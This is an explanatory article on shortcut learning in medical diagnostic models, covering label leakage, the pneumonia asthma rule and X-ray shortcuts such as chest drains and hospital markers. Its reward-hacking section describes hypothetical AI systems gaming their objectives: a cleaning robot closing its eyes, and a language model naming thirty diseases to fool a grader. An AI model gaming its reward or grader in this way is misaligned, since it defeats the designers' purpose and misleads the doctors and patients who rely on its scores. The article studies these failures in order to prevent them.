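# Shortcut learning and reward hacking in medical diagnosis models trained on past cases

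## How a diagnostic model learns from past cases

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes data about a patient and returns a diagnosis, or the probability of a disease or of an outcome such as death. Some models read images such as chest X-rays and mammograms. Others read the measurements and codes in an electronic health record, and language models can also read doctors' notes. Developers usually build these programs by machine learning. They collect past cases with recorded answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels.

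Stored cases show what a disease did to a patient's body, but they also reflect the hospital's routines, the doctors' suspicions and the treatment. A model can match the labels by relying on that other information and still be of little use to a doctor with a new patient. Researchers call this failure shortcut learning or reward hacking, terms that come from different branches of machine learning. It is easier to understand if you know what a medical record contains and when each part is recorded.

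### One admission, from arrival to billing

Take an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman who reaches an American emergency department at 7 a.m. with fever and breathlessness and turns out to have pneumonia. Her record might grow like this:

| When | What enters the record | There at 9 a.m. on day one? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 7 a.m. | Age, complaint, temperature, pulse, oxygen level, nurse's note | Yes |
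| Day 1, 8:30 a.m. | Admitting diagnosis ("fever, possible pneumonia"); orders for a chest X-ray, blood tests and a blood culture | Yes |
| Day 1, late morning | Blood results, X-ray report, first dose of antibiotic | No |
| By day 2 | Full history and physical examination | Perhaps in part |
| Day 3 | Blood culture result, change of antibiotic | No |
| Day 6 | Discharge home | No |
| Days or weeks later | Discharge summary, diagnosis codes, final diagnosis | No |

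Federal law sets two of these limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021) gives a hospital 24 hours after admission to file the history and examination, and 30 days after discharge to complete the record with a final diagnosis. Hospitals also set their own limits. Banner Health, a US hospital group, allows up to seven days after discharge for the summary. So at 9 a.m. on the first day, before anyone has established that the woman has pneumonia, a model could work with her age, complaint and vital signs, a nurse's note, and a list of the tests someone chose to order.

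Many studies take their labels from diagnosis codes, which come from a standard catalogue that hospitals use for billing. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, a documentation page for a public research database drawn from one Boston hospital, trained staff choose the codes by reading the signed notes, and the hospital bills for them at discharge. The table of codes has no column for when anyone first suspected the disease. A researcher can therefore easily feed a model the code for pneumonia alongside the temperature from the first morning of the same admission, as if both had been available then. This error is called label leakage.

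Coding rules also affect what a label means. Under the US CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the principal diagnosis is the condition "established after study" to have been chiefly responsible for the admission. If the doctor's final note for a hospital stay reads "probable pneumonia", the coder enters pneumonia as if it were confirmed. For an outpatient visit, the coder must enter the symptoms instead. Coders can also mark a disease as present on admission when doctors confirmed it only days later, if someone suspected it at admission or it caused a symptom the patient arrived with. These rules are reasonable for billing, but they mean that the "pneumonia" label in the training data covers both confirmed and probable cases, and that a disease marked "present on admission" may not have been known at the time.

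Money can also affect labels. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin, an expensive infusion fluid. Patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while among patients on cheaper fluids only the most severe cases get the code.

Hospital routine also affects the early rows of the record. Wards draw routine blood in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later, and a sample taken at an odd hour often means that someone was worried. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour of a test order predicts death, sometimes better than the test result does. The amount of data is similarly informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000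 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a standard scale, who are gravely ill, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in the healthiest class.

### The training objective

In supervised learning, the usual method, each stored case is a pair. The inputs x might be vital signs or an image, and the label y is, say, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. The model f contains adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and turns x into a probability. A loss function L then measures how far that probability lies from the label. With squared error, an output of 0.8 for a patient with the label 1 costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while an output of 0.3 costs 0.49. Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all n cases:

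minimize over θ: (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Nothing in this formula refers to lungs or bacteria. In an invented example, 1,000 stored admissions include 100 deaths. High blood lactate, which can be a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, appears in 60 of the patients who died and 90 of those who survived. A blood test ordered at 3 a.m. appears in 70 who died and 60 who survived. A rule that predicts death from high lactate makes 130 errors (40 missed deaths and 90 false alarms), while a rule that predicts it from the hour of the order makes 90 (30 missed deaths and 60 false alarms). A procedure that minimizes average error will pick the hour if it can use only one feature. If it can use both, it will weight each by how much it lowers the loss.

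Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) explain in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that a model can reach a low loss using only an incidental part z of the input if, in the training data, z predicts the label about as well as the whole input does. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expression.

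Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, see no reason why a model should not use patterns of care as well as patterns of disease, if it can infer them from its inputs. They agree that a learning algorithm cannot separate the two, because it has no access to what its developers intended, but they point out that human experts use both. A radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. The argument seems right for a model that helps a specialist interpret a test. It is much weaker for an alarm meant to warn doctors of something they have missed, since a blood test ordered at 3 a.m. suggests that a doctor already suspects a problem.

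### AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value

Developers report a model's performance using a few standard measures. An example with ten invented patients is enough to define three of them. Four patients have pneumonia, and the model gives them scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The six without pneumonia get 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs here, and the sick patient scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

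The other two measures need a threshold. If the hospital sends an alert for every score above 0.45, it flags five patients, three of whom have pneumonia. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who trigger an alert, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 3 of 5, or 60%.

If pneumonia were rarer, with sixty healthy patients instead of six and the same spread of scores, the AUROC would still be 0.79 and the sensitivity 75%. But the model would now flag 3 sick patients and 20 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value would fall to 13%. A model with a respectable AUROC can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a ward where the disease is uncommon.

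This is one reason *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUROC alongside other measures, including a calibration plot, which shows whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease, and a measure of clinical utility. But all these measures compare outputs with labels, so a model that relies on the hour of a blood test can do well on them as long as the hour keeps predicting the label.

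### Shortcut learning and reward hacking

The standard definition of shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which describes shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on ordinary benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use. The paper demonstrates this with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes could appear in the other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than appearance.

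At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting the white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing a network on pictures with the same layout cannot show which of these rules it has learned. Collecting more pictures of the same kind usually doesn't help either, because they contain the same accidental pattern.

The definition needs some adjustment for medicine. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) describes shortcuts as features that go with the outcome in the training data but have no causal or physiological relation to the condition. A cue can fit one definition and not the other. An order for antibiotics accompanies pneumonia in almost every hospital, so a model that relies on it might pass a test at a new hospital but would be useless to a doctor who has not decided whether to treat. The following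 definition covers both kinds of failure: a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training records but either does not reflect the disease or will be missing when the model is needed.

Reward hacking is a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, a reward function scores the action, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for easy solutions that maximize the formal objective but defeat the designer's purpose. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If designers notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being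 a good one when people make it a target.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might close its eyes. They trace this to the fact that designers often cannot observe the real goal and have to reward a partial measure of it. Diagnostic models have the same problem, because nobody can compute a reward from the disease itself. The reward has to come from a recorded diagnosis, a grader's judgment or some other stand-in.

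Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined reward hacking mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They showed that when a model may adopt any behavior, including random ones, this condition holds only in trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies. The theorem concerns what is possible and doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) summarizes later experiments as finding that reward hacking increases as models are optimized more strongly on an imperfect measure. The formal definition requires true performance to fall, but for diagnostic models it is more practical to count any rise in the training score without an improvement at the task the score stands for.

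In both shortcut learning and reward hacking, a measured target replaces the intended one, and Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as the use of shortcuts in a reward function. An X-ray classifier trains on a fixed collection of images and labels. Its outputs don't affect that collection, so it can learn only cues that are already there. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training can steer the model toward answers that the grader overrates. For example, if a grader gave full marks whenever the right disease appeared anywhere in the answer, a model could raise its score by naming thirty diseases for every patient, without using any cue in the patient's data. Real reward formulas usually guard against something this crude. A language model trained with rewards on stored cases is open to both problems.

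### Closed cases, active cases and three kinds of test

Supervised training needs closed cases, meaning stored cases with a recorded final diagnosis or outcome. Doctors are still investigating the woman at 9 a.m., so her case is active and has no label yet. According to the CDC guidelines, a definitive diagnosis may take several days. Some patients never get one because nobody orders the test that would reveal their disease. Stored data usually count these patients as healthy, a distortion called selective labeling.

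A model that does well on closed cases may therefore be performing a different task from the one intended. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found many studies whose models identified kidney disease from the same laboratory values that doctors use to define or stage it. Such a model can help sort records, but a high AUROC is no evidence that it could predict the disease in someone who does not have it yet.

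The value of a test result depends on where the test patients came from. In retrospective testing, developers set aside some of their closed cases, usually at random, and test the model on those. This catches overfitting, in which a model has learned patterns that occur only by chance in the training set, but it misses shortcuts because a random split puts the same hospital habits into both the training and test sets.

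External validation tests a model on patients from a hospital or period that supplied no training data. Lasko and colleagues recount that Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and that it failed on data from elsewhere. They write that developers today see a similar pattern, in which adding a second hospital's records to the training data repairs performance there, but the model can be close to guessing again at a third. In the studies that Vallée cites, AUROC commonly fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when radiology models were tested on outside data, and by around 0.04 to 0.10 on average for intensive care models.

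A drop of that size does not prove that a model used shortcuts. The new hospital may see a different mix of patients or define the disease differently. A steady AUROC does not rule out shortcuts either, because some cues are the same everywhere. For example, hospitals generally write discharge codes after the patient has left.

Prospective evaluation deals with that last problem by running the model on patients as they arrive and storing its outputs before anyone knows the outcome, so later information cannot leak into the inputs. Researchers sometimes use the word "prospective" more loosely. One study of high blood pressure called its validation prospective because it tested the model on stored records from the following year, but Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021) objected in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that leakage still undermined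 the result. Even a real prospective evaluation will count a disease that nobody looked for as absent if it takes its diagnoses from the usual billing codes. Avoiding that requires a reference standard, an independent way of deciding who has the disease, such as a biopsy or an assay given to every patient.

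## Pneumonia deaths and the rule that asthma is protective

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists on the Cost-Effective Health-Care project in Pittsburgh wanted a model that could identify pneumonia patients with a very low risk of death, who could safely be treated at home. Treating a case in hospital cost about $7,500, compared with at most $421 at home, where many patients would also have been more comfortable.

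The first data set covered 14,199 adults whom 78 US hospitals had treated for pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The 46 inputs included age, asthma, blood pressure, laboratory results and X-ray findings. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated at lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died. The inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may date from after the decision to admit, which makes them less suitable for guiding that decision.

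One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example rule that classifies a patient under 23 with blood oxygen above a certain level as low risk. The researchers had the program penalize missed deaths more heavily than false alarms. When the penalty was 30 times as large, the rules put 35% of the test patients in the low-risk group, and 1% of that group died.

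### The asthma rule and the neural network

The project's best-known result was published much later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The program had also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. A triage model that used this rule might have sent patients with asthma home. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with both conditions usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

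The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose thousands of internal weights nobody could interpret. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or leaving asthma patients out of the training data, but they worried that there might be similar patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression, which adds up one weight per input. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

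This account rests mainly on the 2015 paper. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as an input but don't state the rule. Caruana worked on the original project, and his team found the pattern again when they trained a new model on the old data, so there is little reason to doubt it. The explanation is less well documented, because the 2015 paper doesn't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how many died.

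The team may also have given up less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on the project's second data set. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that logistic regression reached 0.83 with 1,200 training cases but fell to 0.77 with 1,601, possibly because of how the program selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863.

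### A model that doctors can read and edit

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M). It computes the probability of death p from a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression allows only straight lines for the fⱼ, while a GA2M learns their shapes from the data. Because the model only adds these terms up, a doctor can look at each of the pneumonia model's 56 terms as a graph.

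| Model | AUROC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read. On these data, the readable model did slightly better than both, but the comparison did not include a neural network.

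The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed two patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. The authors suspect the same cause, since these patients may get more care and get it earlier, but they did not test this. Other oddities arose because the hospitals' database used zero for both normal and missing values. It listed 91% of patients with a heart rate of zero and none with a rate between 40 and 120. Patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors skip the test in people who look well. The risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and doctors treating the very old differently might explain the second.

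To edit the model, a doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose a patient's terms add up to −2.5, including −0.3 for asthma, which corresponds to a 7.6% risk of death. Deleting the term gives −2.2, or 10%, and changing it to +0.3 gives −1.9, or 13%. The doctor cannot determine from the data which of these is right. Information about asthma also remains in the inputs for wheezing and for the patient's number of diseases, which counts asthma. Retraining the model without the asthma input may not help either. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input can change the graphs of other inputs correlated with it.

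### Risk under the care that patients received

The asthma rule was an accurate summary of the records. The trouble was that triage asks a different question. Let x stand for what a doctor knows about a patient on arrival, and let Y = 1 mean death. Y₁ is the outcome if the patient gets intensive care and Y₀ the outcome with routine care. Each patient has only one of these outcomes, and the other never happens. If e(x) is the share of patients like x who got intensive care, and doctors based that choice on x alone, then

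recorded risk(x) = e(x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | x) + (1 − e(x)) × P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

A model trained on the records estimates the left-hand side. Someone deciding whether a patient can do without intensive care needs P(Y₀ = 1 | x), the risk without it. The two are equal only if no patient with features x got intensive care or if intensive care did not change the risk.

With invented numbers, the effect of asthma can easily reverse:

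| | 1,000 patients with asthma | 1,000 patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 900 patients, 45 deaths (5%) | 100 patients, 6 deaths (6%) |
| Routine care | 100 patients, 20 deaths (20%) | 900 patients, 108 deaths (12%) |
| All patients | 65 deaths (6.5%) | 114 deaths (11.4%) |

Triage should use the risk without intensive care (the middle row), which is higher for patients with asthma. A model trained only on asthma status and death learns the bottom row instead, where asthma patients die less often. If the hospital then gave routine care to everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, all 1,000 asthma patients would get it and about 200 would die instead of 65.

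Adding treatment to the inputs would solve the problem in this example, but only because the 100 asthma patients in routine care were otherwise like the rest. If doctors had chosen the mildest cases for routine care, the 20% would be too low. If they had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, the records would contain no data on their risk without it.

The Pittsburgh data had a gap of that last kind, because everyone in the first data set was an inpatient. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that they therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Sending patients home or to hospital at random would have produced the ideal data, but they ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill people would have gone home.

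Doctors had treated some of the 2,287 patients in the second data set at home, but the assumption remained. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that following the neural network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in US emergency departments. The network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, including 132 who had been hospitalized. The published counts imply that three of those 132 died or had another dire outcome, such as a severe complication, even with hospital care. Nobody knows how many of the 132 would have had such outcomes at home. The researchers called the estimate preliminary and cited a reassuring result from a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

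### Why more data would not have helped

More records of the same kind would not have corrected the asthma rule. With a million patients, the 6.5% in the table above would be more precise but just as misleading. When Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of different sizes in 1997, the error rate hardly improved beyond about 3,000 cases. External validation would probably have missed the problem too, unless the new hospital treated asthma patients differently. Checking for label leakage would not have caught it, because doctors know about a patient's asthma at triage. Asthma was still a shortcut, because its apparent benefit came from the treatment.

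People caught the asthma error by reading the model, but only because the rule contradicted what doctors know. An error is much harder to notice when the result still fits what doctors expect. If intensive treatment had halved the apparent danger of cancer, the graph would still have shown cancer as dangerous, and probably nobody would have questioned it. The patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain went unnoticed for about twenty years.

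Larger models are harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to go through in the paper, so they showed the six most important ones for each of three patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even an AUROC of 0.95 on data from a million patients does not make a model safe to use, and that an expert must first be able to understand and edit it. That seems right as a minimum requirement, but an expert who has read every graph still does not know what would happen to patients under different care.

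### Accurate models that cause harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model's predictions begin to change treatment. It describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a poor prognosis, but their tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

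Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the first group, 70 survive with or without treatment. In the second, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. Before the hospital uses the model, the model's AUROC is 0.65. Afterwards, the patients with fast-growing tumors go untreated and 20 more of them die, but the AUROC rises to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

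Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen with ordinary treatments, and in their simulations the AUROC of a harmful model sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated (its predicted risks match the observed ones) both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that made no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the predicted survival of 40% would no longer match the observed 20%. The proofs cover a simple case, with a single yes-or-no input and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, and they don't measure how common such harm is.

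The opposite error is to withdraw a model that works. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the pressure never falls, the prediction looks like a false alarm, so the model seems less accurate when treatment works better.

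Retraining can make a harmful prediction worse. In one hypothetical example, a model gives transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without the machines, and the next version of the model, trained on those deaths, gives similar patients no chance of survival. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Hospitals would need to record which outcomes those were.

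A more direct remedy is to predict what would happen under a stated treatment, as the asthma case required. This can make the model less accurate on the recorded outcomes. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), models often give blood-pressure drugs a weight that implies they raise risk when they actually lower it, because people who take them tend to have a higher risk to begin with. Setting the weight to the true causal value makes the model fit the records less well. The paper proposes using one model for the patient's current risk and a second for the effect of changing treatment. The second model still needs evidence of the treatment's effect, either from randomized trials or from records that contain every important reason for the doctors' choices.

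To find out whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or hospitals can use it and comparing their patients' outcomes. Cooper and colleagues proposed much the same trial for their pneumonia models in 1997. This design avoids the ethical problem of sending patients home at random, because doctors still make every decision. Such trials are expensive and can take years, so some researchers are trying to estimate a model's effect from ordinary records. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that these records may not show whether a doctor used the model, and even when they do, they don't show whether its advice changed the decision.

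## Pneumonia, collapsed lungs and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The Pittsburgh pneumonia models used 46 named inputs, so people could find asthma among them and ask why it seemed to protect patients. A neural network that reads chest X-rays starts from tens of thousands of unnamed brightness values. Besides the patient's chest, the image can include the metal letters technicians use to mark left and right, traces of the machine's settings, and any tubes doctors have already put in. A network can learn to use any of these that correlate with the disease in the training data.

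### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network trained at one hospital would work at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources, labelled from radiologists' written reports.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labeled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
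| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The Mount Sinai rate is so high partly because its patients were sicker. Most of its films came from portable scanners, which staff wheel to inpatients too unstable to visit the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The software that labeled the Mount Sinai reports also raised the rate by counting a film as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

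The researchers trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. They then tested each network on patients it had not seen. These are the AUROCs:

| Training films | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

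A developer who had pooled the two collections would probably have reported the 0.931. But the network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, about the same as the networks trained at just one of those hospitals, so pooling had hardly changed its ability to detect pneumonia within either hospital. The higher pooled score came from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other.

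In Indiana the pooled network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The other two networks scored lower still there, so the drop does not mean that pooling did harm. With only 39 pneumonia films from Indiana, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, too wide to say whether pooling helped. But 0.931 was a poor forecast of performance at a new hospital. With the alarm threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network found 38 of the 39 in Indiana but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 other films, so only 1.3% of its alarms were correct.

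### Ranking patients by hospital alone

A simplified example shows how a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals can raise the AUROC. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 films, and 34% of A's films and 1% of B's show pneumonia. A rule that ignores the images gives every film from A a high score and every film from B a low one. If each of the 350 films with pneumonia is paired with each of the 1,650 without it, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the film with pneumonia scores higher, counting a tie as half a win. For this rule, it is about 0.79.

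| Pneumonia film from | Film without pneumonia from | Pairs | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 340 × 990 = 336,600 | 336,600 |
| A | A | 340 × 660 = 224,400 | 112,200 |
| B | B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | 4,950 |
| B | A | 10 × 660 = 6,600 | 0 |
| Total | | 577,500 | 453,750 |

The AUROC across both hospitals is 453,750 / 577,500, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A doctor at hospital A only has to choose among patients at that hospital, so the rule can't help with that choice.

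Zech and colleagues applied the same rule to their real test films and got 0.861. This is higher than in the example because most of the films without pneumonia came from NIH, where pneumonia was rare.

A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do so correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films and 96% of the Indiana films. The metal markers in the corners helped a lot, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network detects small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

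Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the risk either. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test films came from the wards or the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

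None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC on new films from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
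| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the difference in rates grew, its scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, but the pattern is the same whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Since the researchers had changed little else, this is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815.

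### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on later X-rays, while the collapse itself may be subtle.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH films. A radiologist on the team reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked the test films for drains and found them in 80% of those showing a collapsed lung. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on patients without a drain, who most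 needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapse can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert, a collection of Stanford X-rays, and tested them on X-rays from both Stanford and the NIH. They also reported early signs of a similar problem with text on mammograms.

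| Training and test films | AUROC with drains | AUROC without drains |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, tested on NIH (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Stanford, tested on Stanford (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Stanford, tested on NIH (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The gap remained when the Stanford networks were tested at another hospital. Doctors at both hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the cue works at both. External validation alone would have shown that the overall AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.74, but someone had to label the drains to show that the networks depended on them.

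Another possible explanation for the gap is that doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are easier to see. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) accounted for this in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* by sorting X-rays from a Munich hospital by the size of the collapse. About 75% of patients with one collapsed lung had a chest tube, compared with 13% of patients without a collapse. Tubes strongly affected the networks trained on public data, whatever the size of the collapse. In the hardest test, which was to separate patients who had a collapsed lung and no tube from patients who had a tube and no collapse, one of the team's earlier prototypes did no better than guessing.

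*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model that had learned from both X-rays and text. On NIH films, its AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This small gap does not show that the newer model is less affected by drains, because each score compared sick and healthy patients within a single group, and a drain cannot help a model rank patients who all have one. The drain labels were also unreliable for patients without a collapsed lung, because a program had assigned them. The researchers looked at five of these patients' films and found drains in three that the program had marked as having none.

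### COVID-19 and merged datasets

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they would learn. Their first dataset combined 408 positive films, which volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites, with the NIH collection as the negatives. The second dataset, meant to be fairer, took both positives and negatives from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

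The networks did well on new films from the dataset they had trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the network trained on the first dataset with films from the second, it lost half its predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish films also did much worse on the other dataset, so collecting films from one region had not solved the problem.

A drop like this can have other causes. The films in journals might show unusually clear cases, while some infected patients in Spain had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues counted the Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. Simpler networks had the same problem.

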